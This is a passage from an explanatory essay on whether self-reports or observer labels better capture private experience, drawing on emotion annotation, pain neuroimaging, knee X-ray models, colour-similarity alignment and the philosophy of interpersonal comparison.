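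Predictions of valence were much better when the speaker was talking about something that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate the personal significance of each monologue from 1 to 5. The same model's predictions of valence scored 0.8 at level 5, 0.49 at level 4 and close to zero at the lowest two levels. People may show their feelings more clearly when a lot is at stake. Significant monologues may also be more often very happy or very sad, and such strong contrasts make a high score easier to get. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation, because happy and sad extremes would cancel out.

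Body language poses a similar problem. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) tested a model that describes people's emotions from video of them working with a robot. Its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.860 to observers' labels in one study and 0.693 to participants' own reports in another.

### Thanks without gratitude

In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) had 179 people play customers and write to what they were told was a chatbot. Human operators secretly wrote the replies and tried to steer each conversation towards a good, neutral or bad mood. Participants later labelled their own feelings in their first conversation, and three observers labelled the same messages. The observers agreed with one another fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61) but much less with the participants (0.21).

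Observers agreed with each other almost perfectly on gratitude, with a kappa of 0.96. But of the messages marked as grateful by an observer, the participant or both, 56% were marked only by the observer and 28% by both. This is probably because people type "thank you" out of politeness and observers take it as a sign of gratitude. For fear, relief and admiration, more than 70% of the labels came from the participant alone.

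More observers would not help. Suppose Ana is annoyed with a chatbot, at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, but writes so politely that observers guess 40 on average. Single guesses vary around 40 with a standard deviation of 20. If the observers guess independently, the expected squared error of an average over k of them is

30² + 20²/k

The first term is the error the observers share, and the second is the noise, which averaging reduces. Taking the square root gives a typical error of 36 points with one observer, 32 with three and just over 30 with a hundred, and it can never fall below 30. A second panel of a hundred would give nearly the same wrong answer, and people could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation.

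Majority voting can make emotion labels less accurate. If each observer independently has a 60% chance of wrongly marking Ana's message as grateful, a majority of three observers will be wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 will be wrong 98% of the time.

A developer could correct the observers' labels by adding 30 points of annoyance only if every writer hid exactly that much. Ben may complain whenever he is annoyed and write "thanks" only when he means it, while another writer may use "thanks" to hide annoyance. The observers' labels can't show which of them wrote a given "thanks", so the developer has to ask at least some of the writers how they felt.

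Replacing the observers with several language models doesn't solve this either, because models trained on similar text are likely to make similar mistakes. In tests by Li and colleagues, the models' labels agreed with one another more than the human observers' labels did, but most of the models' labels were not ones the author had chosen.

### Why self-reports are not the whole truth

First-party labels also have faults, including their reliance on memory. El-Tawil and colleagues used a second set of recordings, in which actors had rated their own emotions after watching themselves on video. Observers agreed with these ratings far better, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. Watching the video may have led the actors to rate what their faces and voices showed, as an observer would, instead of what they had felt. Actors also try to make emotions visible, so it is hard to tell how much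 of the improvement came from the video.

The choice of labels also matters. Labat and colleagues let people answer that no label on the list fitted. Participants occasionally gave this answer but observers never did, perhaps because participants can notice a feeling that the list doesn't name. In 91% of the cases where observers marked "desire", the participant had not. Someone who wants a refund may not think of wanting it as an emotion.

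People may also adjust their answers to look better. Li and colleagues found many posts that contained emotional language but that their writers had labeled neutral. The writers may have felt nothing, or they may not have wanted to admit to a stranger that an argument online had upset them. The researchers judged that 9.2% of the writers' labels clearly didn't fit the post, but kept them because nobody else could check what the writer had felt. Some of these labels are probably careless clicks, while others may be cases that observers get wrong.

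First-party labels are nevertheless good enough to train on. An international competition, SemEval-2026 Task 2, used texts by American service workers who had answered the question "How are you feeling?" and rated their own valence and arousal (activation). *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came first overall, which prompted GPT-5 with examples of earlier texts and ratings. Its predictions correlated with the writers' ratings at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal, compared with 0.557 and 0.299 for a simple baseline. This task is easier than judging emotion from social media posts, because the writers were describing their feelings on purpose.

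The strong result for arousal came largely from writers whose earlier entries the model had access to. Those entries may have helped it learn how a person expresses excitement, or only which ratings that person tends to give. Some participants gave the same ratings whatever they wrote.

For some purposes, the observer's view is the right target. Li and colleagues give the detection of toxic comments and hate speech as examples. A moderator needs to know how a comment affects the people who read it, even if the writer claims to have been joking. A reader who says "this comment frightens me" is giving a first-party label of their own fear, but the same reader gives a third-party label when they say "the writer is angry". Before collecting labels, a developer has to decide which of these the model should predict.

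### Training on the spread of labels

Majority voting also hides disagreement among the observers. If one of three raters marks a message as relieved, the majority label is "not relieved", just as if nobody had seen any relief. A soft label keeps the share of raters who chose each emotion, here one third. The usual loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible, is binary cross-entropy:

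loss = −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

Here p is the share of raters who chose the emotion and q is the model's predicted probability. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to q to zero gives q = p, so with the soft label the best prediction for relief is one third. That prediction has a loss of 0.64, compared with 1.03 for a prediction of 5%. With the majority label, p is 0 and training pushes the prediction towards 0. Since a text can express several emotions, developers compute the loss for each emotion separately and average the results.

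Treating every rater's vote as a separate training example gives the same average loss as using a soft label. The model that learned from Ana's and Ben's opposite answers to predict "too bitter" with probability one half was in effect using a soft label. But soft labels can't correct an error that all the observers share. If all three mistake Ana's politeness for gratitude, p is 1 and the model learns to predict gratitude with probability 1.

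Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, compared the two kinds of training on 1,677 sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, labelled by three research assistants. Their "hard" labels counted an emotion as present if anyone had marked it, so this was not a test of majority voting. Training on hard labels gave a higher F1 (0.616 against 0.589), but training on soft labels gave probabilities closer to the raters' votes (a cross-entropy of 0.577 against 0.681). Weighting each vote by how intense the rater had found the emotion raised the soft-label F1 to 0.607 and lowered the cross-entropy to 0.548. The researchers trained each model only once. Sentences also had only about two contributing raters on average, so the vote shares are very rough estimates of how a larger group would answer.

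Soft labels still discard information about how people disagree. Suppose two raters mark a sentence as fear and a third marks it as anticipation. For another sentence, one rater marks both emotions, one marks only fear and one marks neither. Both sentences get two thirds for fear and one third for anticipation, although the raters treated the emotions as alternatives in the first case and one rater saw a mixture in the second. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) reports both patterns in the Hemingway labels. When one assistant chose fear, another chose anticipation more often than usual, but a single assistant rarely chose both. Anger and disgust tended to appear together both across assistants and within a single assistant's answers.

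Some apparent disagreement about emotion comes from missing labels. The third assistant labelled only 184 of the sentences. That assistant's F1 agreement with the first was 0.08 when the researchers counted the blanks as "no emotion", and 0.39 on the 184 sentences alone. Raters also differ in how many labels they use. In the GoEmotions data, most raters chose about as many emotions as others who saw the same comments, but one chose nearly two more per comment.

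Recording who gave which answer preserves these differences. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which systems had to predict both the spread of answers and each rater's own answer. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. The three best systems first predicted each rater's answer, then added up the predictions to get the spread. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up, which showed a language model examples of a rater's earlier answers and had it predict how that rater would label a new item.

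Asking a language model about people in general seems to work less well. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026) cites a comparison by Inoshita and colleagues in which language models reliably identified the most common emotion label but did not reproduce the spread of human answers.

The systems' gains from modelling individuals varied a lot. For irony, with 506 raters, the winner got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, slightly better than the 31.6% error rate from always guessing the most common answer. For the paired questions, four raters had judged every item and explained their answers in writing. The best system was off by an average of 8% of the scale, compared with 36% for the same guessing method. Every rater in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so these results don't show how well the systems would predict a new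 rater's answers.

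## Pain: testing reports against the body

A doctor who misreads a patient's pain may withhold treatment, so doctors usually ask patients to rate their own pain. This rating is the standard measure in clinics and in research. *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity* (Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues, 2022) repeats the old clinical rule that "pain is what the patient says it is". Visible damage is a poor substitute for this rating, since some people with badly worn joints report almost no pain and others with healthy-looking joints report a lot.

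People still want a check that doesn't depend on the patient's word. Infants and people with advanced dementia can't rate their pain, researchers want to track how pain responds to treatment, and legal and financial pressures push people to verify patients' reports. Tracking a treatment only requires comparing Ana with herself a month ago, but deciding whether she is in more pain than Ben, or exaggerating, requires comparing two people, which is much harder.

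### The same heat, rated from 0.07 to 10

Hoeppli and colleagues tested whether brain scans could support comparisons of pain between people. They heated a small patch of skin on the lower leg of each of 101 healthy people to 48 °C, 17 times for ten seconds each, while recording brain activity with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen. Participants marked their pain on a line from "no pain sensation" to "most intense pain sensation imaginable", scored from 0 to 10. Their average ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10.

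The heat strongly activated the brain regions that usually respond to pain, but the researchers found no region where the response was related to people's ratings. They also tried the Neurologic Pain Signature, a pattern that earlier researchers had trained to predict pain from scans. It assigns a weight w_v to each location v in the brain, multiplies it by the activity b_v there, and adds up the results:

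signature score = Σ_v w_v b_v

All 101 people had a positive score, so the signature responded to the heat in everyone. But the correlation between people's scores and their ratings was 0.002. A model trained on these participants' own scans reached a correlation of only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. There was no link between scores and ratings for painful cold either.

The scans were sensitive enough to detect some differences both within and between people. Signature scores were higher at 48 °C than at 47 °C within the same people, and those who rated a tone as louder had stronger responses in hearing regions. However, the one-degree rise changed the stimulus, so detecting it doesn't prove that the scans measure the experience. Brain responses also differed between two cold temperatures that people did not rate significantly differently. Hoeppli and colleagues suggest that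 the activity may reflect nociception, the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli, more than how much pain a person feels.

### Sensation or rating habit?

The lack of a link between pain ratings and brain responses could also be evidence against the ratings. If the heat feels the same to Ana and Ben, and Ana just tends to choose higher numbers, their brains should respond similarly.

Hoeppli and colleagues used ratings from an earlier session, with temperatures up to 49 °C, to sort people into groups of low, moderate and high sensitivity. For each person, they estimated how far the temperature had to rise above 43 °C before that person rated it as more painful half the time. The low-sensitivity group needed a larger rise than the other two. Starting from 49 °C, the high-sensitivity group needed a larger drop before rating the heat as less unpleasant, but the groups did not differ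 significantly in the drop they needed to rate it as less intense.

The test uses only the order of a person's ratings. That order stays the same if Ana shifts all her answers up or spreads them more widely, so such habits can't explain why the groups differed.

Other rating habits could still explain the result, because the thresholds came from the same ratings that had defined the groups. Suppose Ben feels the difference between 43 °C and 45 °C but doesn't call anything below 46 °C "pain". He rates both temperatures 0, so he appears both insensitive to pain and unable to tell the two temperatures apart. The test is good evidence against a simple preference for high or low numbers, but it doesn't rule out differences in what people are willing to call pain.

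Brain waves provide a more independent check. In *Neural variability reliably encodes interindividual differences in the perception of pain intensity*, Zhang, Geng and Hu (2025) had people rate a weaker and a stronger laser pulse. People whose ratings differed more also tended to show a larger change in the variability of their brain waves, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.43 in three groups of more than 100 people.

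The difference between average ratings depends on how a person uses the scale, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the probability that a random rating of the stronger pulse exceeds a random rating of the weaker one. If Ana rates the weaker pulse 3 and 5 and the stronger one 4 and 6, the stronger pulse is rated higher in three of the four comparisons, or 75%. Halving all her ratings would halve the difference between the averages but leave the 75% unchanged. The results with this measure were very similar, which suggests that people do differ in how well they distinguish painful stimuli. The measure doesn't show how much the stimuli hurt, since Ben might tell two pulses apart perfectly and find both mild.

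### Replies and larger samples

*Interindividual differences in pain can be explained by fMRI*, a 2024 reply to Hoeppli and colleagues by Gim, Lee and colleagues, reported scans of another 124 people. The established signature correlated with their pain ratings at 0.20, and a model trained on the new scans reached 0.25. Both correlations were statistically significant. When the team reanalyzed the original 101 scans with its own software, it again found no significant link.

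These results conflict less than they seem to. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.20 for the correlation of 0.002 in 101 people, and from about 0.03 to 0.37 for the correlation of 0.20 in 124 people. A true correlation of 0.1 would fit both studies. Even if the true correlation were 0.2, a study of 101 people would have only about an even chance of detecting it.

The reply also weakens one argument for trusting the ratings. Hoeppli and colleagues found no psychological differences between the sensitivity groups, and took this as evidence that traits such as anxiety were not biasing people's reports. But Gim and colleagues combined 11 personal and psychological measures from the same dataset and predicted ratings with a correlation of 0.26. Those traits may change how much people feel, how they report it, or both.

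The largest study so far supports a link between brain scans and pain ratings. In *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used six datasets with 1,046 people in total. They trained a model on scans of 199 people and tested it on another 200, where its predictions correlated with ratings at 0.50 and accounted for 24% of the variation. Ratings in these datasets typically differed from the average by about 1.7 points on a 10-point scale, and the model's predictions would reduce the typical error to about 1.5 points.

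The design may have inflated that result. The researchers divided people into two groups by sensitivity and analyzed a laser pulse that both groups received. It was the stronger of two pulses for the more sensitive group and the weaker of two for the other group, so some of the difference in ratings may come from the range of pulses each group felt. But the model also predicted differences among people in the same group, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.49, so the range of pulses can't be the whole explanation. The correlation fell to 0.32 for the participants Gim and colleagues scanned.

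In *A corticospinal signature for interindividual pain sensitivity* (2025), a model trained on scans of the brain and spinal cord at rest predicted pain sensitivity in new groups totaling 723 healthy people and 46 patients.

The difficulty may arise partly because the strength of the MRI signal varies between people for reasons unrelated to pain. Goltermann and Büchel (2024), in *Reduction of inter-individual variance in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, found no significant link between signature scores and pain ratings in five of six studies. When they subtracted each person's score for harmless warmth from the score for pain, the difference correlated with pain ratings at 0.44. Subtraction removes anything that raises both scores equally, much as comparing tastes with tones removes a person's habit of giving high numbers.

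It now seems likely that scans contain some information about why people rate the same stimulus differently. They still can't show how much of a rating is pain and how much is habit. Suppose ratings are the sum of pain and an unrelated rating habit, and the scan score is related only to pain. Then

corr(score, rating) = corr(score, pain) × √(pain's share of the variation in ratings)

A correlation of 0.5 could mean that the scan measures pain perfectly but pain accounts for only a quarter of the variation in ratings. It could also mean that the ratings reflect only pain and the scan is a mediocre measure of it. A court that used a low scan score to dismiss Ana's rating of 9 would be assuming the first explanation without evidence.

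### Following one person

Comparisons within a person look more dependable than comparisons between people. In *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*, Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain waves of 161 people during painful laser pulses. Differences in brain waves accounted for about 15% of the variation in pain ratings between people. The same pattern predicted ratings when those people repeated the experiment four weeks later, but it predicted almost nothing in a separate group of 111.

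The researchers also studied why a person's ratings of equally strong pulses vary from moment to moment. Brain waves accounted for only about 8% of this variation, but here the pattern also worked in the separate group, where it accounted for about 13%. Because the stimulus was constant, this is better evidence that brain activity is linked to the experience of pain than a scan that distinguishes 47 °C from 48 °C.

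The contrast is somewhat unfair to the comparison between people, because the experimenters had adjusted the strength of the pulses to each person in the separate group. This probably removed some of the differences in ratings that the pattern was supposed to predict. That group also received fewer pulses.

In *Personalized brain decoding of spontaneous pain in individuals with chronic pain*, Lee, Jo and colleagues trained a separate model for each of two patients with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. The patients rated their pain continuously during 23 and 28 scanning sessions over more than half a year. Minute by minute, the models' predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.40 for one patient and 0.51 for the other, but neither model could predict the other patient's ratings.

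Such a model needs a lot of data. Models trained on only the first 12 sessions did not work for either patient, and neither did a model for a third patient who had completed only 12. The method also depends on the reports it might one day supplement, so it can't help someone who has never been able to rate their pain. It might help a patient who expects to lose the ability to speak. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no brain measure has yet shown clinical potential as a substitute for patients' reports.

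### Training on the patient's score instead of the expert's grade

Patients' reports can also reveal what experts' measurements miss. In the United States, Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays get the same grade from radiologists. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, such as from stress. It's also possible that the usual grading system, developed decades ago with white British populations, overlooks physical causes of pain in other patients.

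In 2021, an American research team tested this by training a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays. The network's target was the patient's own pain score, from a questionnaire about pain during everyday movements. The team then tested it on 1,295 other patients. On average, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse on the 100-point questionnaire than other patients, nearly all of whom were white. The team calculated how much of this gap remained among patients with equally severe X-rays, judging severity either by the radiologists' grade or by the network's prediction:

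| Measure of severity | Remaining gap in pain | Share of gap accounted for | Variation in individual pain accounted for (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% | 0.10 |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% | 0.16 |

The network therefore predicted individual patients' pain poorly but still accounted for much of the racial gap in pain. This is possible because the gap is a difference between group averages, and most individual differences cancel out in an average. The gap makes up only about 6% of the variation in pain scores between individual patients.

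The network predicted pain better than the grades did within racial groups, and it remained predictive when the team controlled for race. This suggests that it wasn't just detecting race from the X-rays and predicting more pain for Black patients. The team also found no sign that it relied on body weight or on the hospital that took the X-ray.

The network's performance also depended on which patients were in the training data. When the team removed all Black patients from it, the network's predictions reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grades, on average. A network can't easily learn which features are associated with pain if its training data leaves out the patients who have them.

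The choice of label probably mattered most. If the team had trained the network to reproduce the radiologists' grades, even a perfect network would have accounted for only 9% of the gap. Training on the patients' scores let it learn features that the grades leave out. Those scores also reflect rating habits, such as a tendency to choose high numbers. Unless a habit correlates with something visible in the X-ray, it only adds noise, and training on thousands of patients averages much of that out.

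Replacing the radiologists' grade with the network's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%, under a rule that requires both severe reported pain and severe damage. The team calls this analysis speculative because it had no data on how surgeons decide. The researchers also couldn't tell which features of the knee the network was using.

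These results would not justify using the network to overrule a patient. Its predictions leave 84% of the variation in pain unexplained, so a low prediction is weak evidence that someone is exaggerating. The remaining gap of 6.1 points may come from causes outside the knee or from damage that an X-ray can't show.

### Observers and cameras

Clinicians usually rate patients' pain lower than the patients do, and the difference tends to be largest for severe pain. That is partly because uncertain guesses stay closer to the average, but this doesn't explain why clinicians underestimate pain overall. Observers' judgments also vary with the patient's race and social class.

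How observers respond to others' pain may also matter. In *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, participants received electric shocks and imagined how much shocks hurt another person. Participants who don't feel pain when they watch someone else in pain tended to rate their own pain as worse than the other person's. This tendency was weaker or reversed among those who do. This is only weak evidence that observers underestimate others' pain, because the same shock may hurt one person more than another.

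Automated systems that judge pain from the face can inherit these errors, depending on their labels. A widely used collection of videos shows people with shoulder pain moving their arms. Trained coders scored the movements of facial muscles in each frame, and a formula by the pain researchers Kenneth Prkachin and Patricia Solomon combines those scores:

pain score = brow lowering + max(cheek raising, eyelid tightening) + max(nose wrinkling, upper-lip raising) + eye closure

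Eye closure is scored 0 or 1 and each of the other facial movements is scored from 0 to 5, so the total ranges from 0 to 16. A system trained on this score learns to measure a facial expression. If Ana keeps a straight face through severe pain, the correct label under this score is 0, and a perfect system would report no pain. The collection also includes the patients' own ratings, but a patient rates a whole movement, so they can't be used to label individual frames.

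Other developers use the strength of the stimulus as the label. In the BioVid collection, researchers applied heat at four levels between the point where each person first felt pain and the most that person could tolerate. A system that recognizes the highest level has learned how people react near their own limit, but because those limits differ, it has not learned whether Ana's highest level hurts more than Ben's.

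PainChek, a phone app for people who can't describe their pain, combines automated analysis of the face with a carer's checklist. Its developers validated it on people with dementia by comparing its scores with those from the Abbey Pain Scale, on which a carer also rates signs such as groaning and facial expression. The two sets of scores agreed closely, so the app can probably do much the same job as the older scale. But neither will detect someone's pain if it causes no outward signs.

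Developers could instead test an app on people who can still rate their own pain. That would be a better check if pain shows on their faces the same way it does in people with advanced dementia, but nobody can verify this by asking the people with dementia.

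## What an average of private experiences can measure

With enough raters, an average of pain scores or soup ratings hardly changes from one panel to the next, but it is less clear what the average measures. Suppose the food company's panel gives the chicory soup a mean bitterness of 40 out of 100. The 40 might describe the soup, how it tastes to a normal or skilled taster, or only the people the company happened to ask. If Ana's experience and Ben's can't be compared at all, the 40 may not describe any experience.

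### A property of the soup

If reports are noisy readings of something in the soup, averaging them makes sense for the same reason as averaging several thermometer readings. David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a cask of wine. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The smell panel that reported butter was similarly detecting a real substance, traces of diacetyl.

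In the story, though, each man noticed only one of the two flavors, and the other drinkers apparently noticed neither. A large panel's mean for "leather" would therefore have been close to zero, hiding the flavor that one man had noticed.

A bigger problem is that the mean can change while the soup stays the same. A soup that averages 40 in a town where a third of people can't taste its main bitter compound would average 30 in a town where half can't. Defining the property as the soup's power to produce certain ratings in certain people would require specifying which people.

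Color raises the same difficulty. *Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception* reports that people differ widely in which hues they find warmest. A person's choice at one lightness level predicted their choice at another, with an average correlation of 0.93. Such consistent differences can't be random errors in judging a single property of the light.

### What a good taster would report

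Hume thought it pointless to look for the "real sweet or real bitter", since the same thing can taste sweet or bitter depending on the taster's organs. But he thought some judges were better than others. We don't trust a man with a fever to judge flavors, and we take an object's true color to be the one a healthy eye sees in daylight. For art, his standard was the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, delicate perception and no prejudice, and who have practiced and compared widely.

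By analogy, the 40 estimates how the soup tastes to people in good condition to taste it. This fits the way companies hide the brand, send home tasters with colds and screen their panels.

The main objection is that someone has to identify the good tasters. Hume admitted that the question of how to do this was embarrassing, but replied that it was a question of fact like any other. He also suggested testing a palate on a mixture of small ingredients instead of strong flavors. The company could put a trace of quinine in one cup out of three and see who finds it. That is much better than keeping the tasters who agree with each other, because the company would then be creating the consensus through its choice of tasters.

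But a supertaster could pass the quinine test easily and still be a terrible guide to what customers want. Hume remarked that a very delicate palate can be a great inconvenience to its owner and his friends. Health can't serve as the test either, because people who can't taste certain compounds are healthy. Hume accepted such blameless differences in literature, where a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. He wrote that we look in vain for a standard in those cases, and averaging the scores that readers of these three ages give Ovid wouldn't supply one.

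Hume also appealed to common sense, saying that people would ridicule anyone who ranked the minor poet Ogilby with Milton. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, asked 2,392 people in 19 countries to think of something they found very beautiful and imagine meeting someone who disagreed. Only 7% said that one of the two must be correct and the other not, while 41% said both were correct and 52% said it made no sense to talk about correctness. The first answer was more common in South and Southeast Asia (22%) than in Europe (4.8%), but was the least popular everywhere.

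The poll's wording may have encouraged tolerance, since "I find it beautiful" and "I don't" can both be true. The poll does suggest that Hume's view needs a better argument than an appeal to what everyone supposedly believes, though no poll can show that there is no standard.

### A fact about the people who answered

The most cautious interpretation is that 40 is the mean rating this population gives this soup when asked in this way. Anyone can check that by asking more people, and it may be all the company needs for a sales forecast. The interpretation holds even though some people can't taste the compound, because the mean can be 40 when nobody rated the soup 40.

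This answer is too cautious to explain some results. The network trained on patients' pain scores found signs in the knee that radiologists' grades don't capture, which would be odd if the scores reflected only how patients like to answer questions.

A mean rating can also change without any change in experience. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, reanalyzed a study in which children and adults had rated the similarity of pairs of colors on a 4-point scale. The original researchers had concluded that some judgments change with age. Bosten and Franklin simulated each child by adding noise to an adult's ratings, including random answers for 20% of the pairs at age three and 5% at age twelve. The simulated children showed the same age trends as the real ones.

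The noise doesn't cancel out, because the scale has ends. Suppose everyone's considered answer is 1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Random answers average 2.5, so the mean is about 1.08 if 5% of answers are random and 1.3 if 20% are. The difference between those means is not evidence that children see colors differently from adults, though they may.

### Beetles and inverted colors

The most radical answer is that the panel's ratings are not about the same thing. In *Philosophical Investigations, Sec. 293*, Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might hold different things or nothing, and people could still use the word. If "bitter" names whatever is in each person's box, an average of bitterness ratings is an average of unknown and possibly unrelated things.

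More ratings wouldn't help, because they show only a person's sensations and rating habits combined.

Wittgenstein was attacking the idea that a word like "pain" gets its meaning by labelling a private object, not defending the radical answer. If that object is irrelevant to the word's use, as he argued, then the meaning of "bitter" must depend on things other people can observe, such as grimacing or reaching for the sugar. Ana and Ben would then be talking about the same thing.

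John Locke described an older version of the worry in 1689. He imagined that a violet might look to one man the way a marigold looks to another. Both men would have learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so nobody would ever discover the difference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* explains why people would probably notice if someone's color experiences were swapped. Yellows are most vivid when light, and blues when darker, so a man with yellow and blue swapped would judge the most vivid "blues" to be lighter than the most vivid "yellows". Swapping red with green avoids that problem, but people can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow, so this swap might show too. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker replied that we can imagine someone who sees only shades of gray, with light and dark exchanged. Others doubt that any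 range of experiences could be symmetrical enough for a perfect swap.

Locke's critics rely on relations between experiences. Ana can't show Ben her red, but she can tell him that it is more like orange than like blue. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* describes an approach that defines the quality of an experience by its relations to other experiences. If this approach is right, we can compare two people's experiences by comparing those relations. Even if there is more to red than its relations, we can still use them to detect differences, because two people whose colors are related differently presumably have different experiences.

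### Matching colors without their names

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my “red” your “red”?*, compared such relations in 426 people with typical color vision and 257 color-blind people. Participants judged how similar pairs of colors looked. The 93 colors made 4,371 possible pairs (including each color with itself), and nobody judged more than 162, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time. For each pool, they placed the colors in a space with less similar colors farther apart. Then they removed the labels and had a program match one pool's colors to another's using only the distances.

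In its simplest form, such a program looks for the matching π that minimizes

L(π) = Σ_ij (D_ij − D′_π(i)π(j))²

where D_ij is the distance between colors i and j in one group and D′ contains the distances in the other. Suppose that in the first group red is 1 unit from orange, orange is 4 from blue, and red is 5 from blue. The second group has three unlabeled colors, with A 4 units from B, B 1 from C, and A 5 from C. Only one matching makes L zero: A is blue, B is orange and C is red. Kawakita and colleagues used a version that gives each possible match a probability. They repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups and checked how often the correct color was among the most probable matches:

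| Groups compared | Ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Color-blind and color-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical and color-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The usual method, which keeps the labels, could easily have missed the difference between typical and color-blind vision. In one comparison of the two groups, their distances between colors correlated at 0.66, yet the program matched the colors no better than chance, probably because reds and greens look similar to color-blind people.

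A good match shows that two groups' colors have the same arrangement, but it doesn't prove that they look the same. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* applied the method to language models and found that GPT-4's similarity ratings also align with those of people with typical vision. A standard mathematical model of color matched people on only 4.3% of colors, so the method doesn't always find a good match. Kawakita and colleagues don't conclude that language models see colors. A model could learn the arrangement from what people write, and people's ratings may also partly reflect what they have learned to say about colors.

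Bosten and Franklin object that signals early in the visual system can account for such ratings well, so the ratings can't isolate conscious experience. *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis* raises the problem that people's similarity judgments can depend on which color comes first, while a distance is the same in both directions.

The results also apply only to groups. Masafumi Oizumi, who led the research with Naotsugu Tsuchiya, said in a University of Tokyo press release that the team "could not say anything about individual differences". By the paper's estimate, matching Ana's colors with Ben's would take more than 4,000 judgments from each.

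Even unlimited data could not identify the right matching if the arrangement were symmetrical. Xu and Kanan (2026) show this in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* with nine hues spaced evenly around a circle. Rotating the circle by any number of steps preserves every distance, so nothing in the data distinguishes the right matching from the eight rotated ones. In a simulation, searching 64 times as much barely reduced the error. Real people's judgments of nine such hues did match correctly, because human color experience isn't a perfect circle.

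A taste experiment could have this weakness. If the company crosses five levels of sugar with five levels of acid, and the sensations form an equally regular grid, then swapping sweet and sour preserves all the distances, which would be the taste equivalent of Locke's swap. Xu and Kanan suggest choosing a less regular set of samples. In their tests on 93 sets of features from computer vision models, changing which nine colors they used cut serious mismatches from 75% to 2%.

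### Comparing how strongly people feel

The relations among a person's feelings can't reveal whether all of them are uniformly stronger or weaker than someone else's. Narens and Luce (1983) quote the economist William Stanley Jevons, who pointed out that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another. If the ratio were the same for every feeling, nobody could discover it. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) quotes the economist Lionel Robbins, who made the point more bluntly in 1932: "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) quotes an older complaint from Jeremy Bentham, who likened adding up different people's happiness to adding 20 apples to 20 pears.

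Anyone who picks a soup by its mean liking is making such a comparison. Suppose Ana rates soup A 60 and soup B 40, while Ben rates A 30 and B 40. Soup A has the higher mean, 45 to 40. But if one point on Ben's scale stands for three times as much liking as one point on Ana's, then switching from A to B lowers Ana's liking by 20 of her points and raises Ben's by the equivalent of 30, so soup B would be better for the two of them together.

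List sets out which changes of scale preserve which comparisons. If u_i is person i's rating, the ranking of the soups by their means stays the same when every u_i becomes

a_i + b·u_i

with a separate constant a_i for each person but one positive b for everyone. Adding 20 to all Ben's ratings raises both soups' means equally. Multiplying only Ben's ratings by 3 can reverse the result. Choosing by the mean therefore assumes that a point is worth the same to everybody, but not that Ana's 60 is the same as Ben's 60. To say that Ana likes soup A more than Ben does, the company would need that second assumption as well.

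Rescaling everyone's ratings to the same spread assumes that people's likes and dislikes are equally strong overall, so it doesn't avoid the problem. According to the Mises Institute's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Robbins apparently thought economists could compare people if they made a similar assumption of "equal capacity for satisfaction", but he regarded it as an ethical assumption that economics couldn't establish.

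Some decisions don't require a point of pain to be the same size for everyone. For example, a clinic could count how many patients each treatment leaves with bearable pain. This still requires "bearable" to mean a comparable level of pain for everyone.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi defended comparisons between people, arguing that we make them all the time by imagining ourselves in someone else's place, with that person's tastes and background. He thought this was reasonable because people react in much the same way once we allow for differences in their bodies and upbringing. Nobody can test that assumption directly, and a follower of Robbins could call it a value judgment. But without something like it, Ana would have little reason to believe that Ben feels pain at all.

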